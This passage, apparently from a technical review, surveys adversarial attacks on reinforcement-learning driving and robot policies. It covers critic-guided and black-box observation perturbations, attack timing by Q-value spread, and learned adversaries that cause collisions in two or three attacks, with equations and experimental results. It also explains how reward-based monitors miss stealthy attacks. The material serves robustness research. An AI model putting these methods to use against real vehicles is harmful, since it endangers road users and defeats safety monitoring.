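Du and Driggs-Campbell judged the results by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that define safe driving, including safe distances between vehicles. For each collision, they calculated the proportion of moments in the drive that violated the formulas. A higher proportion means the car drove dangerously for more of the drive and wasn't just unlucky at the end. The Q-value search produced slightly higher proportions than the distance-based search, but the two distributions looked much the same, each with two peaks in similar places. In their results, they report no significant improvement,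 but their conclusion says the Q-value criterion did better.

They explain the weak result with two situations. In one, the car follows another at a safe distance with vehicles on both sides. In the other, a collision is about to happen whatever the car does. With made-up Q-values, the criterion works out as follows:

| Situation | Carry on | Brake | Accelerate | Move left | Move right | Best minus average |
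|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance, vehicles on both sides | 8 | 6 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 11.2 |
| Unavoidable collision | −10 | −9 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0.8 |

The search program receives a large reward for the safe situation and almost none for the dangerous one, because the criterion measures how much the choice of action matters, and in the worst situations the choice makes no difference.

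A classifier trained on human judgements did better. It predicted whether people would label a highway scene dangerous or safe, based on the car's observations, its action and the actions of the surrounding vehicles. In one of the two starting configurations, the median proportion of unsafe moments was 32% when the classifier guided the search, up from 21% with the distance-based reward.

In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) measured how well gaps between an agent's scores for different actions reflect how much reward it loses through mistakes. They used Atari games, not driving. They stopped a game at a chosen moment, replaced the agent's next few actions with random ones and calculated how much reward it lost on average. They then compared this loss with a quick estimate, which was the difference between the highest and lowest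 Q-values or, for agents that output action probabilities, between the highest and lowest log-probabilities. They describe the relationship between the estimate and the measured loss as "noisy, weak".

Calibration made the weak signal more useful. Using 1,000 measured moments, Grushin and colleagues set a limit for each level of the quick estimate so that 95% of the measured losses fell below it. On moments kept aside for testing, between 93% and 100% of losses fell below the limits, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. However, when the quick estimate often misses critical moments, the limits become so high that fairly safe moments look dangerous.

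The warnings again came late. In the shooting game *Beamrider*, the quick estimate was in its top 5% just before 47% of deaths for the agent with action probabilities and 22% for the agent with Q-values. The limits also give a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before it is likely to lose more than a set amount of reward. At the stricter of two settings, the Q-value agent's average margin was 0 one step before death and 0.5 two steps before. Four steps before, it was 0.99, no lower than the whole-game average of 0.97.

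Measuring danger by the effect of random actions misses the same kind of danger as the highway search. If the agent's own next action is about to destroy it, replacing that action with a random one makes the outcome no worse, so the measured loss is low.

### Learning from weaker drivers

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network to estimate the probability that a drive will end in failure, given its starting conditions. The network is therefore an undiscounted cost critic, used once at the start. In their driving test, the starting conditions were the shape of a simulated track, and any collision with a wall counted as failure.

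A good driver fails too rarely to provide enough training data for a network that predicts failures. Uesato and colleagues had the same problem with one of their test agents, a simulated humanoid that had to remain standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a test as long as its training would have produced only about three falls. They instead used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed more often, and gave the network each record's training stage as an input.

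To find a crash, they drew a batch of random tracks, ran the car on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until it crashed. Across five driving agents, this took a median of 5 drives, compared with 1,000 on tracks chosen at random. For the agent that was hardest to crash, it took 11 drives.

The search depends only on how the network ranks tracks by crash probability, so overstating every probability by the same factor does not change which track it selects. Records from weaker drivers can therefore help even though their crash rates are far too high for the final driver, provided that the weaker and final drivers tend to crash on the same tracks. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the final driver fails in ways that its earlier versions never did.

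Testers can also estimate the final driver's overall crash rate without calibrated predictions. They more often test tracks that the network scores as risky, and they give each crash there less weight. If the network's score doubles a track's chance of selection, a crash on that track counts half as much. The estimate is correct on average as long as every track that could cause a crash has some chance of selection, and a poor predictor only makes it noisier. A monitor in a moving car can't correct for poor predictions this way, because it has to assess a single moment that can't be repeated.

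### Where the errors come from

A policy can perform well even if its critic is inaccurate. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that learned value estimators failed to fit the true value function in policy-gradient methods, which include many actor-critic methods. An error that raises all the estimates in a state by the same amount does not change the ranking of the actions, but it can prevent an alarm with a fixed threshold from going off. Grushin and colleagues' agent won nearly every point in the table-tennis game *Pong*, although its network appeared to underestimate the importance of a whole range of situations.

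Overestimation comes from taking the maximum of noisy estimates. Suppose nine accelerations are all truly worth 5 points, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 point too high or too low. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the nine is almost certainly 6. A DQN's training target contains this maximum, so the error passes to the estimate for the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. At γ = 0.99, an excess of 0.01 points per step builds up to about 1 point over a long drive.

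Overestimation can change how the values rank because it is not uniform. It grows with the noise in the estimates, which is likely to be greatest in situations that training seldom covered, such as near-collisions. Value estimates in these situations can therefore be too high to warn of the danger.

Both driving policies with Q-value predictors described above were trained with methods that reduce this bias but do not guarantee accurate values. Zolfagharian and colleagues used double Q-learning, in which one network selects the best action and another estimates its value. Mei and colleagues used an algorithm that computes the training target from the lower of two critics' estimates.

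Searching for the lowest value produces the opposite error. The scene with the lowest estimate among thousands of candidates may be one whose value the critic has badly underestimated, rather than the most dangerous one. Uesato and colleagues drew new batches of tracks partly for this reason, since the track with the highest predicted risk overall might not be risky at all.

The rarity of collisions is another source of error. If drives last 300 steps and one in 1,000 ends in a crash, the last ten steps before a crash make up one in 30,000 training steps. Estimating their values accurately does very little to reduce the average error that the network is trained to minimize.

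Because crashes are rare, calibration is also hard to check. If a monitor assigns a crash probability of 0.1% to each of 10,000 drives, about ten should end in a crash, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. If the true risk were half the monitor's estimate, about five drives would crash, which is within that range, so the count would not reveal the error.

More data of the same kind cannot correct errors in unfamiliar traffic. A critic outputs a value for any scene, and the value alone does not show whether the scene resembles anything in the critic's training. The highway monitor can detect some new situations because they produce combinations of rounded Q-values absent from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the system in such cases but chose to ignore the new combinations, since few occurred in their tests, which used the same policy and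 simulated highway as the training drives.

Hostile traffic could defeat the monitor if the critic gives a dangerous scene the same Q-values as an ordinary safe one. Grushin and colleagues leave open whether attacks on an agent's network would lower its safety margins, and how accurate those margins would remain outside the simulator.

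## Altering what the car observes

Most of the countless small changes an attacker could make to a car's observations do little harm. To find a harmful one, the attacker can use a critic, Q(s,a), which estimates the value of every action in the current state, and search for the altered observation that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest value.

Let o be the correct observation, δ the change to it, and π(o + δ) the action that the policy then takes. The attacker solves

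minimise Q(s, π(o + δ)) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input number i

The limit ε keeps the change to the observation small enough to be mistaken for sensor error. The critic evaluates the action in the true state s because the car will carry out the action in that state.

Suppose a policy observes only the gap to the car ahead, in metres, and brakes at 8 − 0.3 × gap m/s². The true gap is 20 metres, so the car brakes at 2 m/s². Let Q in this state be −(braking − 3)², which is highest when the car brakes at 3 m/s². Braking at 2 m/s² gives a Q of −1. If the attacker reports a gap of 22 metres, the car brakes at only 1.4 m/s² and Q falls to −2.56.

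The attacker can use the chain rule to find which way to change the reported gap to lower Q. Each extra metre of reported gap reduces braking by 0.3 m/s², and near the current setting, each extra m/s² of braking raises Q by 2. Each extra metre therefore lowers Q by about 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Understating the gap would help the car, since a report of 18 metres would lead to braking of 2.6 m/s² and raise Q to −0.16.

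The example also shows why the rating must use the true state. An attacker who looked for the false scene with the lowest value would report a shorter gap, because a shorter gap looks more dangerous. The car would then brake harder and be safer.

With many inputs, the product of slopes becomes

∇_δ Q(s, π(o + δ)) = J_π(o + δ)ᵀ ∇_a Q(s,a)

where J_π lists how strongly each input number affects each part of the action, such as steering and braking. The attacker changes the observation by a small step against this gradient, cuts back any number that exceeds the limit, and repeats. This works only if the action varies smoothly with the observation. A DQN picks from a short list of actions, so the attacker has to choose a harmful action first and then look for an observation that makes the network rank it highest.

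### When the critic is wrong

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, 2018) used a critic's gradient in this way. The attack depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic in the braking example wrongly put the ideal braking at 1 m/s², its output would fall as the car braked harder, so the attacker would understate the gap to the car and bring its braking closer to the true ideal.

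Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) addressed this weakness with the Robust Sarsa attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The attacker uses temporal-difference learning to train a new critic for the finished policy, and penalises the critic if its output changes sharply when the action changes slightly. This makes the critic's gradient more reliable for the attacker to follow.

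An attacker often has to train a critic because proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method, normally trains one for state values (V) but not for action values (Q). V alone is not enough to compare actions.

Another attack from Zhang and colleagues, the action-difference attack, does not use the critic, so it still works when the manufacturer has deleted it. The attacker looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities most, regardless of whether the change makes the car less safe. In the braking example, the attack ranks reports of 18 and 22 metres equally because each changes the braking by 0.6 m/s², although one helps the car and the other harms it.

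### Why raising the reward can make a car unsafe

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied policies whose training keeps reward and safety cost apart. Training maximises the expected reward V_r while keeping the expected cost V_c at or below a limit κ. Each quantity has its own action value, Q_r or Q_c, so an attacker has two obvious options:

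- The maximum-cost attacker chooses the δ that maximises Q_c(s, π(o + δ)).
- The maximum-reward attacker chooses the δ that maximises Q_r(s, π(o + δ)).

The maximum-reward attacker pursues the same goal as ordinary training and might seem to be helping. A small example shows why it is dangerous. Suppose a car can drive a route at three speeds, and the designer accepts a collision chance of at most 1%:

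| Speed | Reward | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 8 | 0.2% |
| 10 m/s | 10 | 1% |
| 12 m/s | 12 | 5% |

The best permitted speed is 10 m/s. An attacker who lowers the car's speed reading can make the car drive at 12 m/s, which raises the reward and makes a collision five times as likely.

The general proof relies on the fact that, by definition, no policy within the cost limit earns more reward than the best permitted policy. So if altered observations make the best permitted policy earn more than it otherwise would, its driving must exceed the limit. Liu and colleagues call policies that earn more than the best permitted one "tempting".

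The proof requires the original policy to be optimal, the altered driving to be among the policies the designer could have chosen, and the permitted changes to be large enough to raise the reward. Trained policies are rarely optimal, and an attack on an overly cautious one could raise its reward without breaking the limit, so only experiments can show how trained policies respond.

A second result is that the optimal policy's expected cost equals the limit κ exactly, provided that policies can be mixed across drives, so such policies have little safety margin. If the expected cost were below κ, the designer could use a riskier, higher-reward policy on a small share of drives and raise the average reward while keeping the average cost within the limit.

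Liu and colleagues also limit how much damage one altered observation can do. It raises the expected discounted cost by at most

2Lε × (p + γ/(1 − γ)) × C

Here L measures how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with its observation, p is the highest probability that any action leads straight to a violation, and C is the largest cost of a single step. They take p as a reason to keep a safe distance from danger. But their experiments use a discount factor γ of 0.995, which makes γ/(1 − γ) equal to 199, while p is at most 1, so distance hardly affects the bound. Halving L would halve the bound.

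### Tests on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested these attacks on simulated robots (a small wheeled car, a drone and a four-legged "ant"), not on road vehicles. In the run tasks, the robot earns reward for moving fast and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a corridor. In the circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside that area.

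Liu and colleagues trained the policies with a version of PPO that adjusts the penalty for cost during training, with a cost limit of 5 per drive. The attacker could change each input number by up to 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Each entry in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost. They also tested an attacker that minimises reward on four of the tasks.

| Task | No attack | Minimum reward | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
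|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 / 0.2 | 497 / 0 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone, run | 346 / 0 | 265 / 0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant, run | 703 / 1.3 | 498 / 0.03 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car, circle | 447 / 1.3 | – | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707 / 4.6 | – | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant, circle | 187 / 4.5 | 68 / 1.2 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Altering observations to minimise the reward cut the reward by 11% to 64% but did not increase the cost on any of the four tasks. Altering them to maximise the reward increased the cost on all six tasks. In the car's run task, where a drive lasted 200 steps, the cost reached 184 while the reward rose by 11%.

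The action-difference attack lowered the reward but barely raised the cost, and on the car's circle task it raised it less than random noise did. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that collects less reward may also stay away from risky areas. A version that altered observations only when the cost critic's output was high produced average costs between 1.8 and 29.

The maximum-reward attack sometimes lowered the reward, by a third in the car's circle task and by 83% in the drone's. With an exact critic and a complete search, it could not have lowered the discounted reward, because the attacker can always leave the observation unchanged. The losses therefore suggest that the critic was inaccurate or the search was incomplete.

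The maximum-cost attack also fell short. Liu and colleagues prove that no attack within the same limits can cause more discounted cost than a true maximum-cost attacker, yet the maximum-reward attack caused more cost on three of the six tasks. One reason may be that Q_c is estimated as if all observations from the next step onwards will be correct, but the attacker alters every observation. Maximising Q_c can therefore miss harm that builds up over many steps, such as a gradual gain in speed. The cost critic may also have been trained on few violations, because the policy rarely commits any.

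The results were similar for a policy trained with a different method, FOCOPS. In the car's circle task, the maximum-cost attack raised the policy's cost from 0 to 31. The maximum-reward attack raised its cost from 0 to 49 and its reward from 304 to 383.

### What a high value can hide

These attacks are a serious problem for anyone who treats a low reward value as a sign of danger. At each step, the maximum-reward attacker makes the car take the action with the highest predicted reward that it can find. In the car's run task, a monitor tracking reward would have shown an improvement while the car broke the rules almost continuously.

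A monitor that reads the value estimate is also unreliable if the critic receives the same altered observations as the policy. When the attacker reports a gap of 22 metres instead of 20, the critic's input describes a safer scene, so the value estimate would probably rise just as the car brakes too gently.

Liu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if the reward does not fall. They argue that an operator would notice a car that fails to arrive in time but might not question one that arrives early. An alarm for unusually high rewards could catch some of these attacks, though its designer would have to decide how high a reward should trigger it.

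How far the result carries over to driving depends on what the reward includes. The run tasks reward speed but account for the speed limit only in the separate cost, so reward and violations rise together almost by design. The Tartu reward penalises crashes, so an attacker who maximised it would rarely gain from causing one, but could gain from violations it omits, such as driving round the stop line. An attacker who minimised it would have good reason to cause a crash.

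A separate cost critic avoids this problem but gives an attacker who obtains it a direct guide to unsafe actions.

### Several vehicles at once

When several learned policies share a road, one can make up for another's mistake. If an altered observation makes one car fail to give way, the next car may brake and prevent the collision. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that accounts for this response in teams of cooperating policies. The attacker can alter only some members' observations.

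The attacker first chooses harmful actions for the compromised members:

maximise over a_M the minimum over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)

Here a_M stands for the actions of the compromised members, a_U for the normal actions of the others, and v for small corrections the others might make. The inner minimum finds the corrections that would best limit the damage, and the outer maximum selects the actions that do the most harm despite them. The attacker then searches for bounded observation changes that bring each compromised policy's output as close as possible to the action selected for it. Q is the cost critic in one version and the reward critic in another.

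In one driving test by Zhu and colleagues, six vehicles crossed a simulated intersection without traffic lights. The cost rose when nearby vehicles came within a set time of colliding. The attacker altered one vehicle's observations by up to 0.04 per input number. The average cost was consistently higher when the attacker chose its actions by the new method than when it skipped that step, especially in the version with the cost critic. The attack was strongest when it allowed for moderate corrections by the other vehicles. Because the cost measures near misses, the increase does not show how many more collisions the attack would cause.

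More detailed figures come from a robotics experiment in which six policies jointly controlled a pair of simulated hands. Each step with one finger beyond its permitted range added 1 to the cost. With three of the six policies compromised, the cost-critic version raised one team's cost from 0 to 21.4, compared with 18.6 for the ordinary maximum-cost attack. Both figures had standard deviations above 9, so the advantage is small compared with the variation. The team's reward rose slightly, from 619 to 627.

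Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the added cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised policies. They suggest that compromising more policies could therefore matter more than making larger changes to observations. In the hand task, the added cost grew more slowly than the bound. Going from one compromised policy to three multiplied it by 1.6 to 3.2 in the cost-critic version, depending on how the team had been trained, while the bound grows ninefold. Larger observation changes did not always strengthen the attack. With two or three compromised policies, it worked best at an ε of around 0.06.

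The attacker also needs access to the policies, the critics and the full state of the scene, and must finish each search before the next decision. The search took about 0.6 seconds per step in the hand simulator, but decisions at Xie and Liu's intersection are only 0.25 seconds apart.

### Attacks learned from recorded drives

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, showed that an attacker can manage without the victim's policy or critics. Their attacker has 20 recordings of safe drives and a simulator for the same task, and uses them to train three networks:

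- A danger score, ĉ, learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from drives by the attacker's own policy.
- That policy, π̂, learns to earn reward while avoiding high danger scores, and it later stands in for the victim.
- A prediction network, f, learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.

During the attack, the attacker looks for the bounded change δ that maximises

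ĉ( f(o, π̂(o + δ)) )

This attack has the same structure as the critic-guided attack, except that the prediction network and the danger score replace the critic. The prediction starts from the correct observation because the real scene has not changed. The danger score covers only the next observation, so it does not estimate total future cost as a surrogate value network would.

The attacker has no labels marking states as safe or unsafe, so ĉ measures how much a state differs from the safe recordings. To test whether this distinction mattered, Fan and colleagues trained other scores on shuffled labels, using the victim's own policy gradients for this test. In a car-circle task similar to the one above, the proper score did the most damage, with an average cost of 101, but the shuffled scores (53) still did more damage than random noise (39).

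The attack can also use recordings from a policy other than the victim. Fan and colleagues tried 11 pairs of independently trained policies, using one policy's recordings to attack the other. The median resulting cost was 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. Keeping the network secret therefore offers limited protection if someone publishes recordings of safe drives for the same task.

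The driving test used one map in the MetaDrive simulator, with drives of up to 1,001 steps. The cost was the number of steps above 10 km/h. Without an attack, the policy averaged 0.01 such steps per drive. The attack raised this to 7.7 at the smallest of three limits on changes to the observations and 11.9 at the largest. The average reward was 257 without an attack and between 247 and 256 with one, so the attack was again hard to detect from reward.

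At all three limits, this attack caused more speeding than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, even though those had access to the victim's critics. This may be partly because the critic-guided attacks calculated their gradients without accounting for the victim's speed filter, which adjusts actions after the policy chooses them.

The results were less consistent on four simulated robot tasks. The attack did better than random noise in 9 of 12 combinations of task and limit. It beat both critic-guided attacks in 4 of them.

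Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy received 130 numbers, of which 128 summarised a camera image and the other two gave the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker changed these numbers directly, as someone who had broken into the robot's software might, rather than deceiving the camera. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, and ε was 0.1.

| Attack | Access to the victim's networks | Runs that left the track |
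|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | None | 0 of 5 |
| Action difference, through the attacker's policy | None | 10 of 25 |
| Danger score, through the attacker's policy | None | 17 of 19 |
| Maximum cost | Cost critic | 3 of 10 |
| Action difference | Policy | 5 of 5 |
| Danger score | Policy | 5 of 5 |

The robot's own cost critic was a poor guide for the attack. Fan and colleagues report that its output was nearly constant within the permitted changes to the observation, and that following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. The comparison with Liu and colleagues' attack is imperfect, because this victim had a critic for V_c only and they had to adapt the method. Still, the result illustrates the problem that Robust Sarsa addresses, which is that the victim's critic helps an attacker only if following its gradient leads to more dangerous driving.

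When the attacker had access to the victim's policy, the action-difference attack did as well as the one using the danger score, unlike in Liu and colleagues' simulations. Almost any large steering error on a narrow track takes the robot off course, so an attacker may not need to know which errors are dangerous.

### When a crash improves the safety score

Most of these experiments measure damage by the total cost of a drive. The total is the average cost per step times the number of steps, so an attack that ends the drive early can lower it. If a car breaks a rule in 10% of 300 steps, its cost is 30. If it breaks the rule in 25% of steps but crashes after 80, its cost is only 20.

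Fan and colleagues found this effect in a simulated drone-circle task. As they raised the limit on observation changes from 0.01 to 0.20, the average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of drives that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The total cost peaked between those limits. It fell from 55 at a limit of 0.05 to 43 at 0.10, even though the larger changes did more damage. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the violation rate and the share of drives that end early alongside the total.

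The same effect may explain the drone's results on the circle task in Liu and colleagues' table, where the two critic-guided attacks cut the reward by about 80% but produced a cost of only 20 to 24. If the drone often crashed, it would have had little time to accumulate reward or cost.

The MetaDrive test has the same problem. Colliding or leaving the road ends the drive without adding any cost, so an attack that crashed the car immediately could score close to zero. The low speeding totals therefore cannot show how often the attack caused a collision. For the physical robot, Fan and colleagues counted every step that it failed to drive after leaving the track as a violation, so leaving the track could never result in fewer violations than continuing to drive.

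## Choosing the moment to attack

Most of the attacks described so far alter every observation in a drive. An attacker who alters only a few is harder to detect and may do just as much damage. On a clear road, a car that briefly steers or brakes wrongly can correct itself at the next step, but the same error in a busy junction can cause a crash.

Action values measure this difference. An attacker who forces action a in state s and then leaves the car alone costs it

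V(s) − Q(s,a)

If the attacker strikes several times, the expected loss over the drive is the discounted sum of these differences:

loss = E[ Σ γᵗ (V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ,aₜ)) ]

Steps without an attack add nothing on average. The states sₜ are the ones the car reaches under attack. Each attack changes the states that follow, so the best combination of moments is hard to find. A 30-step drive has over a billion possible combinations of steps to attack, so attackers rely on shortcuts.

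### The spread of Q-values

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack when the policy prefers its best action to its worst by a wide margin. For a DQN, they first turn the Q-values into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

p(a) = e^(Q(s,a)/T) / Σ_b e^(Q(s,b)/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly differences in Q affect p(a), and Lin and colleagues set it to 1. When the gap between the largest and smallest p(a) reaches a chosen threshold, the attacker alters the observation so that the network ranks first the action it would otherwise rank last.

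Here are three states with three possible actions each:

| Q-values | Value of the state | Softmax gap | Loss if the attacker forces the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4.9, −5 | 5 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 5, 4.9, 4.8 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| −5, −5.1, −5.2 | −5 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

The first two states have the same value, but only the first is worth attacking. Attacking the third, which has a low value, would achieve almost nothing because the drive will go badly whatever the car does. The level of the Q-values shows how well the drive is likely to turn out, and their spread shows how much one forced action could change that.

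A wide spread in value estimates is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a warning system. In Du and Driggs-Campbell's failure search, the safe car with vehicles on both sides is a good target because one wrong swerve would cause an otherwise avoidable collision.

The softmax gap also depends on how many good actions there are. Suppose that eight of the nine accelerations at Xie and Liu's intersection have a Q-value of 5 and the ninth has a Q-value of −5. Each good action gets a p of about 0.125, so the gap is only about 0.125, although forcing the ninth action would reduce the value by 10. If one acceleration has a Q-value of 5 and the other eight have a Q-value of 4, the gap is 0.16, although the attacker can reduce the value by only 1. Subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest avoids this problem.

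The gap also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every reward by ten would leave the best driving policy unchanged but reduce the gap in the first row of the table from 0.52 to 0.27. An attacker therefore has to choose a new threshold for each victim.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games, not on driving. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking every step. In *Pong*, altering the image just as the ball reached the paddle made the policy miss, but altering it while the ball was far away had no effect. They also attacked policies trained with A3C, an actor-critic method. These policies output action probabilities, so the attacker can use the gap between the highest and lowest probability to time the attack and needs no value estimate.

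### Waiting for a high value

A simpler rule is to attack when the value estimate is above a threshold. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) altered the image in *Pong* only when the policy's own critic gave the original image a value above 1.4, because they wanted to attack when the policy was about to score.

The attacker used the value estimate to choose which images to alter, about 120 per game. This did much more damage than altering every tenth image, or about 125 per game. The value estimate therefore helped with timing the attack, at least in *Pong*, where the value rises shortly before a point and a single miss can lose the point.

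Driving rewards usually accumulate steadily, so a high value may only mean that the road is clear. Of the three states in the table, a high-value trigger would select the first two without distinguishing between them. A low-value trigger would select the third, but it would also select a car waiting at a red light. Liu and colleagues timed one of their attacks to when a cost critic's output was high. That output at least measures danger, but the attacker may no longer be able to change the outcome in a dangerous state.

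### Predicting the damage

In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) criticised Lin and colleagues' rule for considering only the effect on the current step. This is not quite fair to the DQN version, since Q-values include later rewards. However, Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the car drives normally afterwards, and they are only as accurate as the critic.

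Sun and colleagues' critical-point attack replaces the critic with a prediction of what will happen. The attacker trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and then proceeds as follows at each step:

1. Predict where the car will be M steps later if nobody interferes.
2. Predict where it will be if the attacker forces particular actions during the next N steps and the policy drives afterwards.
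3. Compare the two states using a measure of danger chosen for the task.
4. Attack if the difference exceeds a threshold, and otherwise move on to the next step.

The test used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with N = 1 and M = 3. The attacker measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the road and compared 200 steering angles at every step. At step 36 of one drive, it predicted that no angle would do enough damage, so it waited. At step 64, it predicted that one angle would take the car far enough off its line by step 67, so it attacked.

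Altering a single step made the car crash or lose control in most cases. The method predicted which attacks would cause a crash with 81.5% accuracy. On a policy with a fixed list of steering angles, Lin and colleagues' rule needed about 80 steps, or 20% of the drive, to have the same effect on the reward.

The two methods also chose different parts of the track. The critical-point attack concentrated on a corner, where the car was unstable, while Lin and colleagues' rule often selected a straight, where an error did little harm. Sun and colleagues explain that the car earns more reward on straights, so its preference for the right action is strong there. Another possible reason is that this policy was trained with A3C, so the rule used action probabilities instead of Q-values. Training can push these probabilities close to 0 and 1 wherever one action is consistently a little better, even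 if a mistake would barely reduce the reward. The result is therefore weaker evidence against using the spread of Q-values to time an attack.

The critical-point attack requires more knowledge than a threshold on Q. The attacker must predict the car's movements and the policy's responses, and must choose a suitable measure of danger. Sun and colleagues tried using a low predicted reward instead of such a measure, but the predictions became inaccurate when they looked further ahead. Distance from the centre works as a measure on an empty track, but it is inadequate at a junction, where a car centred in its lane can still be about to hit a lorry.

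Other road users also make prediction harder. Lin and colleagues had earlier used predicted images to plan a series of attacks to lead a game character to a chosen state. The attacks succeeded within 40 steps more than 70% of the time in three games, but did worse in the two with several randomly moving enemies.

### Training an adversary to choose

An attacker can train a second policy, the adversary, to decide when to attack and which action to force, instead of designing a timing rule. Sun and colleagues also proposed an early version, whose reward was the negative of the victim's. It needed one to five attacks to disrupt policies in two Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, but they did not test it on driving.

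Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, applied this idea to a car turning left across traffic at a junction without lights. Each drive was simulated in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and lasted at most 30 steps. The policy controlled only the car's acceleration and observed the motion of the car and the six nearest vehicles. At every step, the adversary received the same observation, the action the car was about to take and the number of attacks left. It output one number that determined whether to attack and another that set the target acceleration. A standard gradient method then searched for a small change to the observation that would make the policy choose that acceleration.

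The victim earned v/15 per step, where v is its speed in metres per second and 15 m/s is the maximum, and lost 1 point for a collision. An adversary that earned the negative of this reward would do best by keeping the car still rather than making it crash. A car that never moves collects no points, whereas one that drives at full speed for 15 steps and then crashes collects about 14. Fan, Lei and colleagues therefore gave the adversary 1 point for a collision and nothing otherwise.

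The table shows collision rates over 100 test drives for victims trained with four algorithms, the last of which was designed for safe driving. The numbers in brackets are the average number of attacks per drive. The random attack aimed for a random acceleration at every step.

| Victim | No attack | Random, every step | Learned, every step | Learned, with limited attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
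| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

Two or three well-timed attacks caused almost as many collisions as constant attacks. With a second method for computing the changes, the limited attack reached 89% to 98%. The random attack was much less effective despite altering far more observations, but it had neither well-chosen timing nor a useful target, so this comparison does not separate the effects of timing and target.

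The paper summarises these results as a collision rate above 90% within three attacks in most cases. Three is an average, and some drives took more. When the researchers capped the number of attacks during testing, three or four were enough for a collision rate above 70% in most cases.

The paper also reports that limiting the attacks improved "attack efficiency" by at least 130% over constant attacks. This score is the collision rate multiplied by e^(−0.05n), where n is the average number of attacks. For the PPO victim, it rises from 0.41 to 0.85 even though the collision rate falls slightly, so the improvement comes entirely from fewer attacks.

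In lighter traffic, collision rates under the limited attack fell to between 64% and 84%. An adversary that set the car's acceleration directly, instead of altering observations, caused collisions at a similar rate of 70% to 84%, so the number of vehicles available to hit probably limited the collision rate, rather than the attacker's ability to mislead the policy. Even without an attack, one victim policy crashed in 32% of drives in lighter traffic.

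The victim policies were not strong drivers. They were trained for 12,000 steps, equivalent to 400 full-length drives, and a policy with more training might recover from errors that these could not. The attack also needs more access than the paper's "black-box" label suggests. The adversary uses only observations and actions, but the gradient methods that compute the changes need the victim's network or a substitute for it.

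### What the adversary's critic estimates

*Less is More* trains its adversary with PPO, so the adversary has its own critic. The adversary's only reward is 1 point for a collision, so this critic estimates the discounted chance of a crash, like the cost critics described earlier. However, the estimate assumes that the adversary will keep attacking whenever its policy selects an attack.

The victim's critic estimates future speed and collisions in normal driving. Its values cannot be calculated from those of the adversary's critic, or vice versa. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction and will reliably find a safe gap. The victim's critic gives this state a high value. The adversary's critic may also give it a high value, because one false observation could send the car into the path of a lorry. If a crash is unavoidable, the victim's value is low while the adversary's is again high.

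The adversary's estimate also depends on the number of attacks left, although that number does not affect the traffic or the victim's value. With one attack left, the adversary must choose between striking now and waiting. If striking now would cause a crash 40% of the time and striking at the next step would do so 70% of the time, then at γ = 0.99 waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69, compared with 0.4 for striking now, so the adversary should wait. A fixed threshold on the victim's Q-values does not account for better opportunities at later steps.

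During training, each drive stops as soon as the adversary has used its last attack, so a crash even one step later brings no reward. This encourages the adversary to keep an attack in reserve, and may partly explain why it used only about three per drive whether the limit was 5 or 10.

### Learning from earlier attacks

An adversary that can attack only a few times and gets no reward until it causes a collision may rarely succeed early in training, which leaves it little to learn from. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, addressed this by giving the adversary examples. They kept only the drives in which adversaries from *Less is More* had caused a collision, and removed many of the steps without an attack. They then trained an "expert" to imitate the remaining decisions.

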